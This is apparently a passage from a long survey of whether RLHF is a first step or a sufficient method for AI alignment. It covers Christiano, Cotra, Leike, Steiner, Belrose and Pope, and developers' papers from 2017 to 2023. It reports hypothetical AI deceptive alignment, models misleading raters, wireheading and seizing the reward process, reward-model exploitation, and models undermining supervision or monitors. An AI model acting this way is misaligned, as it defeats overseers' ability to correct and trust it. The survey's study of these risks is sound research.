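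The most concrete reason to see RLHF as a first step is that more complex methods use the same technical ingredients, especially a reward learned from an overseer whose time is expensive. Christiano considers debate and recursive reward modelling plausible ways to align mildly superhuman systems, and says both build directly on RLHF. Teams working on them should therefore have reused much of RLHF's technique and mainly changed how the overseer judges. A successor that worked without learning from expensive judgements would be evidence against this argument.

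Finally, Christiano wanted alignment researchers to practice turning theory into working systems. He says Yudkowsky often dismisses plans as too complicated to work, although some of them are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters. Christiano thinks people can build complicated things in small steps, and that most practical difficulties shrink as they learn from experiments. If he is right, experience with RLHF should help even with very different later methods. This is hard to test because nobody can see how the same researchers would have done without that experience.

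None of these reasons applies to every project that improves RLHF, and Christiano explicitly denied that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. He favoured projects on rare but disastrous failures, tasks whose results people cannot easily judge, and models that seem to have information they leave out of their answers to users.

### Cotra's three reasons

A reader of Cotra's 2022 post on takeover asked why people concerned about safety worked on RLHF. Cotra answered that many of them, "certainly including Paul", agreed that human feedback alone would probably lead to takeover. In his own account in January 2023, Paul Christiano also treated plain RLHF as inadequate in the long run, but he was more guarded and left open whether the serious problems would arrive before AI had transformed society.

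Cotra gave three reasons for the work:

1. **The alternatives were worse.** Companies might instead have trained AI systems on fully automatic rewards, such as those for winning games or proving theorems, and waited for them to become smart enough to generalise to being helpful. Safety researchers wanted to move the culture of the laboratories toward human feedback.
2. **Other methods needed it.** Debate, recursive reward modelling and training models to be interpretable tend to build on human feedback, so researchers had to get it working fairly well before they could test them.
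3. **It gave a realistic baseline.** To find out whether a new alignment method is any good, researchers need to compare it with something that developers would actually use.

The argument that other methods need human feedback is close to Christiano's point about shared ingredients, and the argument that RLHF provides a baseline adds usefully to it. The claim that the alternatives were worse is different, because it gives companies a reason to adopt RLHF even if nothing better ever follows. Researchers who acted on that claim were trying to make RLHF the default in place of automatic rewards. If Cotra is right about their motives, the widespread reliance on RLHF that critics point out is partly something its developers wanted.

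She guessed that safety researchers should no longer spend much time refining pure human feedback, for instance by finding tricks to make it use less data, and said that the practitioners she had talked to largely agreed. She mentioned OpenAI's recent work on critiques as a step toward debate.

Another reader tentatively objected that companies need RLHF for their products and would develop it anyway, so safety researchers could leave it to them and work on the failures it doesn't fix. Christiano agrees that someone would have developed RLHF eventually, but he thinks doing it earlier was valuable because it let people start on the next step sooner. That head start helps only if the next step is ready to begin, and because of his mistake about model size, some of it was probably wasted.

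### What Christiano said before ChatGPT

By 2023, Christiano was answering people who blamed him for RLHF's consequences, so he had a motive to describe it as a first step. His earlier writing and interviews are therefore better evidence of what he intended.

His early post *Efficient feedback*, on the website Arbital, discusses how to train a question-answering system on people's ratings when ratings are expensive. He suggests training an "evaluator" to predict the ratings and using it to train the system, with both learning in parallel. He also considers asking for comparisons instead of scores, because raters can keep comparing answers as the system improves, whereas scores would need constant adjustment. Together, these ideas make up most of RLHF. The post is undated, but he describes the technique as something researchers still had to get working, which suggests that he wrote it before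 the 2017 experiments.

He gives two motives in the post for making feedback cheaper. He thought that methods with more human involvement tended to be better for controlling AI, and that cheaper feedback would make them more competitive. The cost of feedback was also already slowing research, so reducing it "would help us study scalable mechanisms for AI control today". The first motive resembles Cotra's point about automatic rewards, and the second is a short version of the argument that RLHF was a first step.

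The clearest evidence is *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), a set of slides dated January 2017, five months before the RLHF paper. Christiano describes a procedure in which an expert first trains a weak agent. The expert and agent then work together and think for longer to find better decisions, and the process repeats. He includes a code fragment that defines a function called "hopefully_aligned_agent" but leaves its body blank. He also lists unsolved problems, including how to ensure that the expert and agent together outperform the agent alone while remaining aligned.

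He listed expert feedback as one of three ways to train the first agent, along with imitating the expert and inferring the expert's goals from behaviour. The slides show that he meant to go beyond an unaided overseer, but not that he thought RLHF had to come first.

In a 2018 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, Christiano described amplification and debate as attempts at a scalable solution. He said that many existing techniques relied, sometimes implicitly, on a person who could understand what the AI was doing, and that they would struggle once the AI was much smarter than its overseer. For amplification, he imagined 20 people supervising someone very slightly more capable than any of them. He said it was an open question whether the 20 could divide up the job well enough to supervise that person.

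He also said that human judges are so expensive to consult that debate would need models that approximate them, and that training such models is RLHF's main technique. Researchers would also have to build up basic engineering skill before anyone could use debate at scale, which matches the reason he later gave about experience. He was less confident that debate would work even with all this in place. He compared the judge to someone who knows no calculus listening to two quantum physicists argue about a particle accelerator, and worried that the winning answer might be the easiest to defend instead of the true one.

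In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called RLHF "the most basic thing you can do". He said he was interested in it partly because it makes clear its underlying assumption that a person can tell which of two behaviours is better. He did not think it was the best approach even where that assumption holds. He also discussed cases where people want AI help because they don't know which option is better, such as choosing between two versions of an infrastructure bill.

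By then Christiano also saw limits in the methods that were supposed to come next. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all depend partly on breaking a hard task into easier ones. But some questions, such as "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?", can't be answered that way, because someone has to go and look. A neural network absorbs many such facts in training, so it may contain information that its overseers and their assistants cannot work out. Christiano proposed using training to write a reference manual that would give people this information. He thought even that would fall short, because some of what a network learns cannot be put into a text that people could use.

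The intention was on record before both the 2017 paper and ChatGPT. This is strong evidence of what Christiano intended but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI intended, since the company didn't have to share one researcher's priorities. Some details, such as the conversation with Amodei, still depend on Christiano's memory. His account of Irving has independent support, because Irving was the lead author of the 2018 debate paper.

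### What if the whole approach is impractical?

A critic can accept all of this and still say the work was worthless. If people can never judge the work of superhuman systems, even with AI help, or if such systems nearly always learn to deceive their judges, then a more efficient way to learn from human judgements is a first step toward something that cannot succeed. It may even do harm by making a doomed approach look promising and weakening what should be a firm consensus against it.

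Christiano concedes that this would be a "pretty powerful argument" if the premise were true, because most of the benefits he claims would not be real. But discovering that RLHF has fundamental problems would still help researchers choose better projects, and the engineering experience could be useful for a different approach.

He doesn't accept the premise. He replies first that almost all the arguments that the approach must fail apply only to AI above human level, and it is unclear how far above. The method might not have to last forever, because AI systems trained this way could help develop a replacement if they can do a large share of alignment research before human judgement becomes unreliable. In 2021 he thought AI might transform the world before it regularly did things people couldn't understand.

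Christiano said in 2018 that the trouble would probably begin long before human-level AI, because AI abilities are so uneven. A system can be far better than people in one subject and worse in many others. He later gave the example of an AI system that writes emails for him. If it has sent a hundred billion emails, it may know much better than he does which message will get a reply. He could wait to see whether he gets a reply before rating the email, or rate the system after three years by whether it had helped him build a lasting friendship. Waiting makes the results easier to judge, but it also gives the system more opportunity to manipulate whatever he uses to judge them.

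Where human judgement fails therefore depends on the task and how long the overseer waits, so "above human level" is too rough a description.

His second reply concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because it is waiting for a chance to pursue some other goal. He calls it a completely open empirical question how likely this is once developers take simple countermeasures. He thinks existing arguments show that deception is plausible but "definitely can't get you to 90% rather than 50%". A 50% chance of deception would leave RLHF a real chance of working, which is enough to make research on it worthwhile. But it would be a terrible risk to take with a powerful system, so his reply gives little reason to feel safe about using RLHF.

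Christiano also thinks the critics underestimate how much researchers can improve on RLHF. He hopes that adversarial training and better feedback from people working with AI systems would give a good chance of aligning modestly superhuman systems, and that those systems could then help with the harder problems.

This plan needs time between the arrival of modestly superhuman systems and vastly superhuman ones. In 2021 Christiano guessed that one to five years would separate AI systems that double human productivity from systems that make human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance that the gap was only about a month. A gap that short would leave almost no time to test or correct a successor to RLHF.

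## The case that training on feedback may be enough

Christiano thought plain RLHF was inadequate in the long run, though it might be good enough until something better was ready. Others have said that it solves most of the problem, or that very similar training could be all that alignment needs. Critics of RLHF are therefore responding to a view that some people hold, but it matters who those people are and what they assume.

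### The "80%" estimate

In 2022 a user of LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, asked other readers whether they didn't think RLHF solves outer alignment. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that would give the intended behaviour if a model fully achieved it. Inner alignment means that the trained model actually pursues that objective. Raters who miss a mistake cause an outer alignment problem, and MIRI's comparison with evolution is about inner alignment.

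The asker wrote that RLHF solves "80% of the problems of outer alignment" and would probably be part of the solution. The number was a rough impression, and the asker made exceptions for models exploiting flaws in what people reward and for work beyond human supervision, where people don't know what the right behaviour is. The second exception covers most of the critics' worries, so even the asker was not claiming that RLHF would be enough for superhuman systems.

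One reader answered that RLHF was no advance on outer alignment, because it gives people a reward button without specifying when they should press it, and animal trainers have long worked that way. The discussion turned to an old thought experiment of Yudkowsky's, in which an AI learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people. Even after a million pictures, the AI might count a microscopic smiley face as happiness. If it maximised what it had learned, it would then make as many of these faces as it could.

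A defender replied that RLHF should be compared with earlier rewards, such as the hand-written ones for Go, StarCraft and Atari, and that a reward learned from people can withstand more optimisation before it produces something nobody wanted. On this view, outer alignment comes in degrees, and it is still disputed whether better RLHF, together with methods like debate, could withstand enough optimisation to automate most alignment research.

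A hand-written reward can also produce a backflip, the asker's example of a task where RLHF succeeds and such a reward fails. The developers, whom Segerie quotes in his compendium, said they spent two hours writing a reward by hand and got a backflip that worked but was much less elegant. The sceptic also objected to calling this alignment, because by the same standard, making a language model bigger solves the "pretend to be Barack Obama" alignment problem.

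The sceptic had described RLHF in practice as hiring casual online workers to think about each task for a few seconds. A researcher who had worked on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by searching the web, said this was wrong. WebGPT's raters had a 17-page manual, had to pass a trial that the researchers checked by hand, and spent an average of ten minutes on each comparison. The model also supplied citations to help them. The researcher estimated that collecting better judgements took about a third of the project's effort, or two thirds including the citations. The sceptic accepted that the raters spent minutes rather than seconds but thought this changed little.

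Raters judge much better after ten minutes with sources to hand than after a glance, which matters for any claim about how far RLHF can go. But the WebGPT researcher didn't say that such judgements would be enough either. In line with the building-block view, the researcher was most excited about giving raters help from models, seeing this as the main hope of keeping up with more capable systems.

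Segerie, who had once taken RLHF for a reasonable solution himself, reused several of the answers in his compendium.

### Steiner's reply

In December 2022, Charlie Steiner objected to the view that RLHF, iterated amplification or debate solves outer alignment. He argued that all three reward claims for being "most convincing and palatable" to people instead of for being true, an objection Segerie's compendium also quotes. This matters because people make systematic mistakes and find some lies more attractive than the truth. Steiner cited recent politics as evidence and warned readers not to assume that only the other side believes such lies.

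His argument goes beyond the usual complaint about unaided raters because it covers two of the methods meant to replace them. If it is correct, RLHF is also in doubt as a building block. So far, though, it shows only that these methods give models an incentive to mislead. Debate's designers knew about that incentive and hoped that an opponent with the same incentive would expose the lies, which experiments can test.

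A reader asked Steiner how this could lead to disaster, arguing that almost any reasonable supervision would discourage an AI from killing everyone. Steiner answered that supervision would only discourage getting caught. If the AI learned that interfering with the reward process increases its reward, it would have a motive to take that process over. The reader pointed out that this danger, often called wireheading, exists for every kind of reinforcement learning, even with a perfect reward for telling the truth. Steiner agreed that without wireheading the AI probably wouldn't kill everyone, and would go back to plans that deceive its raters.

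By the end, Steiner and the reader were using different standards. Steiner wanted an objective that gives an AI reason to do the best things. The reader wanted one that leaves people alive and in charge, since they could then fix any other problems in the ordinary way, through trial, invention and regulation. By that standard, the reader thought RLHF had solved the important part of outer alignment.

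This is close to a claim that training on feedback is enough, but the reader set aside wireheading and inner alignment to reach it. Like Christiano's bound for low-stakes decisions, it also requires people to notice problems while they can still act on them.

### What a model might learn from human judgements

Steiner's objection is about the training objective, but a model can learn something better than its objective requires. Suppose raters who read both French and English train a model to translate between them, and someone then asks it to translate a language that it learned from its original training data but that no rater can read. It should do well if the feedback taught it to convey the meaning of a text. But if it learned to write whatever a rater would accept, it could make up fluent text instead of translating.

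As long as the raters catch every mistake in the French, both habits earn the same reward, so the feedback alone cannot determine which one the model acquires. That depends on what the network had already learned and on which habit is easier for training to find. An optimist can say that a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has already largely learned what honesty and helpfulness are, so a modest number of judgements is enough to pick them out. This argument is weaker if the raters make consistent mistakes, because then, as Cotra argued, the habit of pleasing them earns more reward.

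Jan Leike described the extreme form of this hope in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments he had worked on at OpenAI. He called it the "RLHF YOLO story" (from "you only live once"), in which a developer collects a lot of feedback on tasks people can judge and then hopes for the best. He said this might work if the model "really, deeply groks human values" from the few preferences it was given. He had been sceptical, but thought researchers should run the experiment.

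When small models supervised larger ones in place of humans, the larger models often outperformed their supervisors on standard language tasks, but barely did so at predicting which response people prefer. Leike took this as "some amount of evidence that RLHF will not, in fact, scale", though he said it was an argument by analogy, since people differ from small models. It is still more direct evidence than the optimists had that RLHF would scale.

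A model that generalises poorly in this way might do mediocre work on hard tasks rather than rebel. Leike calls such a model "under-elicited", meaning that training has failed to bring out abilities it has. He then made what he called a "bold claim", that anyone who learned to bring out a model's abilities fully would also have solved much of the problem of deception.

One of his reasons is that developers use models to judge and monitor other models. If shady behaviour is easier to detect than to produce, a monitor working at full ability should catch an agent of about the same size. Another reason is that a model using all its ability on its assigned task has none left for plotting. He conceded that a model could wait and act only on rare occasions, but it would still have to use some of its ability on every task to decide whether to act.

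The argument about monitors is the better of the two. Checking whether it is being watched might take very little of a model's ability, and a developer could easily miss so small a loss. But both arguments depend on developers having learned to bring out a model's abilities on work they cannot judge, and Leike's results suggest that ordinary human feedback does not do this.

Like Christiano, Leike hoped to align a system only slightly smarter than people and let it help align its successors. Feedback would then have to generalise only a short way. But Leike acknowledged that alignment research is itself hard to judge, though he thinks judging it is easier than doing it.

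### Belrose and Pope

In late 2023, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's essay "AI is easy to control" put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They called it "a tail risk worth considering", as quoted in Steven Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. In September 2023, Pope won a $50,000 first prize from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. His prize essay argued against the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to new areas and it stops sharing human values.

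Belrose and Pope compare training an AI with raising a child. Parents cannot see or adjust what happens in a child's brain, so they rely on crude tools such as example, reward and punishment, yet most people turn out reasonably well. AI developers can read every number in a network and adjust it to change the model's behaviour. They also control everything the model sees, and can reset its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like. If crude methods mostly work on children, these more precise methods should work better on AI.

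Belrose and Pope also respond to Cotra's scenario. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly makes small changes to a network's numbers in whatever direction improves its score. They argue that a secret plan to kill people would take up circuitry that the network could use to do its job better, so training would tend to dismantle the plan. This is a good reason to doubt that a model would keep a useless plot for long, but it is less persuasive if the plot improves the model's score. In Cotra's story, deception earns extra reward whenever the raters are wrong, and gradient descent would strengthen it in those cases.

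Byrnes objected that people can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and their brains don't necessarily erase it. Belrose replied that she saw no reason to expect the human reward system to erase every secret desire, and asked how anyone knew it wasn't doing so. Byrnes also thought the comparison with children gives parents too much credit. In his view, children become kind mainly because evolution gave them innate drives to fit in and care about others, and nobody yet knows how those drives work. An RLHF reward model instead learns the preferences of adults.

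The essay's argument depends on how future AI is trained, a condition that Byrnes says the essay never states. As he understands them, Belrose and Pope expect the most powerful future systems to be trained much like current language models, by predicting human text and then fine-tuning with RLHF or something similar. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI, one that keeps learning while it works, and he says their evidence would be worthless for it. If they are right about the training, he finds many of their optimistic claims "pretty plausible", though he finds many pessimistic claims plausible too.

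The condition makes this a real argument that RLHF-like training may be enough. But the argument also relies heavily on the prior training on human text and on the ability to inspect and test a network.

Even a reliable technique could fail to prevent a disaster. Byrnes thinks some people would deliberately build an AI with strong goals of its own, for profit, fame or curiosity, and he thinks that alone makes takeover likely. This is a stronger objection to the 1% figure than to the claim that AI is easy to control. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects to the claim about control itself, on the grounds that "you die if you get it wrong" and cannot then give the model a thumbs-down and retrain it. This is the catastrophe problem again, since repeating an experiment many times helps only if the experiments resemble the situation in which failure would be fatal.

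The optimistic view persisted after 2023. Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he held a version of it. In 2026, readers were still arguing over what the blogger Bentham's Bulldog meant by "RLHF" when he discussed whether current methods would lead to catastrophe by default.

### Anthropic's optimistic scenario

Unlike the views above, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) was an official company statement. It describes a possible world in which RLHF and Constitutional AI "are already largely sufficient for alignment". Constitutional AI is the company's version of RLAIF, in which a model judges outputs against a written list of principles. In that world, a safety failure is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The main remaining dangers are more familiar, such as toxic outputs, deliberate misuse, job losses from automation and shifts in power between countries.

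Anthropic did not say that this scenario is the real one. It aimed its research mainly at a harder scenario, in which catastrophe is a real danger but a large scientific effort could avert it. It also considered that alignment might be essentially impossible, in which case nobody should build very advanced AI. It did not assign probabilities to these scenarios. It said that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless, and compared the problem to that of a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

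Anthropic also said that good behaviour by existing models could not show whether training on feedback would be enough, because the most pessimistic possibility might look just like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. It concluded that people should act as though they might be in the pessimistic world until they have enough evidence that they are not. This makes it hard to read the document as a proposal to rely on RLHF, even though Anthropic took seriously the possibility that RLHF and closely related methods would be nearly enough.

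A reader objected that Anthropic couldn't prepare for every possibility at once, because training ever more powerful models in order to study them is fairly safe if alignment is easy but very risky if alignment is nearly impossible and deception appears abruptly. The objection is strong, because a company that builds frontier models without knowing which case is true has accepted the larger risk. In 2026 Hubinger, an alignment scientist at Anthropic, remarked that there was not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence, which suggests he did not think existing methods had solved the problem.

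## What developers wrote about RLHF, 2017 to 2026

Anthropic conceded in 2023 that RLHF and Constitutional AI might be nearly enough, but it planned for the possibility that alignment would be harder. OpenAI and DeepMind, where researchers developed the modern version of RLHF, left a longer record, most of it from before ChatGPT. The researchers had no famous product to defend and few critics to answer then, so what they wrote is good evidence of what they thought RLHF was for.

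### Games and simulated robots, 2017

In the June 2017 paper, Christiano and five colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind hid the real reward from learning agents and had contractors compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractors got a one- or two-sentence description of the task and averaged three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained with the real reward.

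The researchers used 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games, and the results were more mixed. In Qbert the agent never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score because the raters gave credit for any progress toward overtaking. A day's computing for one game cost about $25, and 5,000 comparisons would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The researchers thought that at those prices there was little left to gain from using fewer comparisons.

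They also found that when all the feedback came at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score, which led to very long rallies.

Christiano and colleagues connected their work to the worry, which they traced to Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others, that AI systems' objectives might not match human values. They wrote that being able to communicate people's real objectives to an agent would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns". In the long run, they wanted powerful systems to serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

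Calling RLHF a significant step does not amount to claiming that it is sufficient. It is harder to tell what the step was meant to lead to. For future work, the paper suggests more efficient learning and a wider range of tasks. Its conclusion does not mention amplification, debate, or raters who cannot tell good behaviour from bad. "Building block" is still the best label, because Christiano had sketched a version of amplification in his slides five months earlier. But someone who read only the paper could reasonably have thought that the remaining work was to make human feedback cheaper and use it more widely.

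### A research direction, 2018

Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published the most useful document for critics in November 2018. It set out a research programme based on reward modelling, their term for the kind of training that RLHF uses, and reported no new experiments. They wrote that reward modelling was meant to be "a one-stop solution for this entire class of safety problems".

Leike and colleagues used the term "design specification problems" for cases in which an agent has incentives that its user did not intend. For example, an agent might have reason to prevent people from switching it off, cheat when nobody is watching, or escape containment. They thought that aligning an agent requires solving all of these problems.

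They supported the ambition with a short proof that a suitable reward exists. Call everything an agent has seen and done so far its history, $h$, and let $H$ be the set of histories in which it behaves as the user intends and avoids all these problems. Now define a reward that checks every so often whether the agent's history belongs to this set:

$$r(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \in H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

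As long as $H$ is not empty, an agent that maximises this reward perfectly will always behave as intended.

The proof is correct, but it shows only that anyone who could tell aligned behaviour from misaligned behaviour in every case could reward the aligned kind. Leike and colleagues listed the questions it leaves open: whether a reward model could represent such a reward function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and apply it correctly to new situations, and whether the trained agent would then come close enough to maximising the reward.

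They also wrote that success was not guaranteed and that nobody should read the paper as "a plan that, when executed, achieves agent alignment". The research was supposed to find out whether reward modelling could scale. They aimed for a "minimal viable product", good enough for people to say with confidence that new systems were better aligned than existing ones, and they set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow.

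"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) lists many difficulties with its approach, which suggests that it wasn't offering a complete solution. It describes agents exploiting mistakes in the reward as possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling. It reproduces results from an earlier Atari experiment in which researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. The predicted score kept rising while the real score collapsed. The paper also notes that some outcomes are so costly that an agent has to avoid them without ever having experienced them. Even a correct reward might not produce correct behaviour, because training can stall or the agent can meet situations unlike those it trained on.

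"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) said that unaided people could not use reward modelling for some tasks, such as judging machine code or the effects of putting a new gene into an ecosystem. For such tasks it proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants trained in earlier rounds help people evaluate the results. It left open whether the assistants' small errors would grow from one round to the next.

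The "one-stop solution" was reward modelling with AI help for the overseer. A critic can fairly say that Leike and colleagues hoped to solve specification problems completely with a method built around human feedback, and that they thought this was the most promising direction available. RLHF was therefore a very important building block, but they denied that unaided human feedback would be sufficient.

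### Learning to summarise, 2019 to 2021

The next three papers came from OpenAI and moved the method to language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues first trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People chose the best of four continuations 5,000 times, and the researchers used those choices to train a model that people preferred to the original at least 86% of the time.

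Ziegler and colleagues then trained the model to write summaries, using 60,000 human choices. Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which kept it accurate. In a sample of 30 summaries of news articles, 29 contained only statements that the article supported, compared with 6 for the original model. But the raters also preferred the first three sentences of a text to a human summary of it. The researchers suspected that raters were looking for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy.

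This was a small oversight problem on a task anyone can judge by reading carefully. The researchers blamed the quality of their data and planned to collect it differently.

One of their programming errors shows how much a model's behavior depends on the reward. The error reversed the reward's sign, so training pushed the model toward the lowest possible ratings. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. Training continued overnight while the researchers slept. They suggested letting any rater stop a training run that is going wrong.

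Ziegler and colleagues said their work mattered for both capability and safety. On safety, they argued that amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all require people and AI systems to communicate, and that people communicate complicated ideas in language. They called the use of human preferences in language tasks "a step in the direction of scalable reward learning for language". Three years before ChatGPT, they were clearly presenting their work as a building block for those methods. They added that language models were probably not yet ready for the methods in full.

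A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fixed much of what had gone wrong. They collected judgements in large batches, trained the raters closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The team used about 65,000 comparisons to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43%.

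The same team trained several models against one reward model, optimising some much more than others. They found that a little optimisation improved the summaries, but with too much, people's preferences eventually became the opposite of the reward model's predictions.

Stiennon and colleagues described their methods as "promising steps towards mitigating the risks from such capable systems", meaning future systems whose mistakes would be harder to spot and more serious. They said the methods suit tasks where people can evaluate the results. They were "particularly interested" in extending human feedback to tasks where people can't easily do so. For these, they suggested training AI systems to help with the evaluation, citing the 2018 paper on iterated amplification, so RLHF is again one part of a larger method.

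In the third paper, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (September 2021) tried to build part of the larger method. They trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels without requiring the raters to read them. A simple program cut each book into passages. People wrote summaries of some passages and compared the model's summaries of others, and the researchers trained the model on both kinds of data. The program then joined the summaries, usually 10 to 13 at a time, for the model to summarise again, until one summary covered the whole book. At every level, raters only needed to read the text the model had just summarised. The researchers estimated that each judgement would have cost over 50 times as much if raters had to read the whole book.

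About 5% of the books got summaries as good as human ones. Most of the others read like lists of events. Errors at the lower levels carried over into the higher ones, and training on all the levels did no better than training on the first few parts of each book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model reported a marriage proposal. A rater who had seen only that passage would have had little reason to object. Wu and colleagues also pointed out that small signs of growing love or resentment might be left out of a chapter summary, even if they add up to one of the book's main themes.

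Wu and colleagues wrote that their main interest was "scaling human feedback to hard problems", which they expected to be a critical part of alignment. They described their method as a form of both iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. Of these papers, theirs is the best evidence that developers meant what they said about building blocks, because they combined RLHF with one of the proposed extensions on a realistic task. But a person can still judge a summary unaided by reading the book, so the experiment dealt with work that is tedious to check, which may be quite different from work that nobody can check.

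### InstructGPT becomes the default, January 2022

Four months later, Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike announced that the InstructGPT models, which were trained with RLHF, were now the default on OpenAI's API, which lets customers build on its models. Their post, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (27 January 2022), said this was the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research to its product.

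Raters preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT also made up facts less often and produced slightly less toxic text. OpenAI found no significant improvement in how often the models produced sexual or violent content or insulted protected groups, though neither model did so often. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing power and data used to train GPT-3. OpenAI thought of this training partly as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out with prompts.

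From this point, RLHF was also a default in practice. The models customers used were not trained in exactly the same way, but they had learned from the same human feedback through a "similar but slightly different" method, according to a footnote in the post. OpenAI also said that safety depends on deployment as well as training, and that it would review customers' applications before they went live, filter unsafe text and monitor for misuse.

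The announcement gives critics some support. Lowe and Leike called the models "far from fully aligned or fully safe", but the faults they listed were ones people could see, such as toxic text, invented facts and obedience to harmful instructions. They also discussed whose preferences the models should follow. They promised to "keep pushing these techniques" to improve the alignment of "our current and future models", but did not warn that the method would become unreliable once people could no longer judge the work. A customer could easily have concluded that alignment meant RLHF and that future models would be aligned the same way.

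Part of the explanation is how developers used the word "aligned". The InstructGPT paper, following the 2018 DeepMind paper, used it for a model that acts in accordance with its user's intentions. A model that follows instructions better is more aligned in this sense, even if nobody knows how to control a much more capable one. This usage is reasonable, but a company can truthfully announce progress on alignment while readers who worry about superhuman AI think it is claiming much more.

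Leike probably did not think RLHF would be enough. He had written in 2018 that it needed help on hard tasks, and he had helped manage the book project, which provided some of that help. The omission probably reflects the audience, who wanted to know what had changed in the product. Even so, OpenAI told its customers much less about the limits of RLHF than its researchers had told other researchers.

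### Two halves of one statement, August 2022

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), signed by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, set out a plan with three parts: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI, and training them to do alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the plan but praised OpenAI for publishing it.

OpenAI opens the section on human feedback by calling RLHF its "main technique for aligning our deployed language models today". Later in the section, it writes that it does not expect RLHF to be "sufficient to align AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities. A critic can quote only the first statement to show that OpenAI relied on human feedback, while a defender can quote only the second, which looks like a flat denial of the view that critics attribute to the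 company.

In one short section, OpenAI said that RLHF was its working default and that it was not a sufficient method. These statements are compatible because the first is about models OpenAI had already released and the second is about a future system. OpenAI said it treated them differently because most tasks on its API were not very hard for people to supervise and the released models were not smarter than people. In the second statement, OpenAI also called RLHF "a core building block" for the alignment proposals it was most excited about.

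OpenAI also wrote that once models took on work that is hard to check, such as finding every flaw in a large body of code, they "might learn to tell our human evaluators what they want to hear". Many critics later raised this oversight problem against OpenAI.

OpenAI's main answer was recursive reward modelling. It cited the book summaries, a model that looked up facts on the web and supplied quotations, and a model that wrote critical comments on its own summaries. People who saw the comments found 50% more flaws on average. OpenAI was also preparing a set of coding tasks that people would find very hard to judge without help.

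Critics would do better to quote this document's plan for automating alignment research than its "main technique" sentence. OpenAI believed that "even without fundamentally new alignment ideas" it could probably build systems aligned well enough to make substantial progress on alignment research, and it hoped eventually to hand over "almost all of the cognitive labor" to them. The plan required RLHF with AI-assisted raters to be good enough for a system that would do most of the work of aligning its successors, though not to align AGI. An untrustworthy system in that role would have plenty of opportunity to do harm.

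OpenAI acknowledged that this plan was risky because the least capable models able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous, a point readers later focused on. It also said that AI assistants could magnify subtle biases in the judgements they were meant to improve, and that lessons from InstructGPT might not carry over if AI development changed abruptly. It added that the hardest part of alignment might be unrelated to the training signal, in which case a good signal would be necessary but not sufficient. The company also said it was underinvesting in robustness (how models behave in unfamiliar conditions) and interpretability (what happens inside them). Both are relevant to the catastrophe problem, which better raters cannot fix.

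### Superalignment, July 2023

OpenAI published *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, signed it. They wrote that OpenAI had no solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI, and that existing techniques such as RLHF "will not scale to superintelligence" because they depend on human supervision.

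OpenAI used the same four-line argument as RLHF's critics, but to justify starting a new research team. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to use over four years. The goal was to build a roughly human-level AI system that could do alignment research, then run it at great scale to work on aligning superintelligence. To train that system, OpenAI planned to have AI systems help evaluate other AI systems, and to study how models generalise from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't.

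OpenAI also acknowledged the catastrophe problem, though only in a footnote. It wrote that assumptions besides raters' ability to follow the work might fail, including that models generalise well once they are in use and that they are unable to detect and undermine supervision during training. It proposed to look for the problem by searching automatically for problematic behaviour and internals, and by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its methods would catch them.

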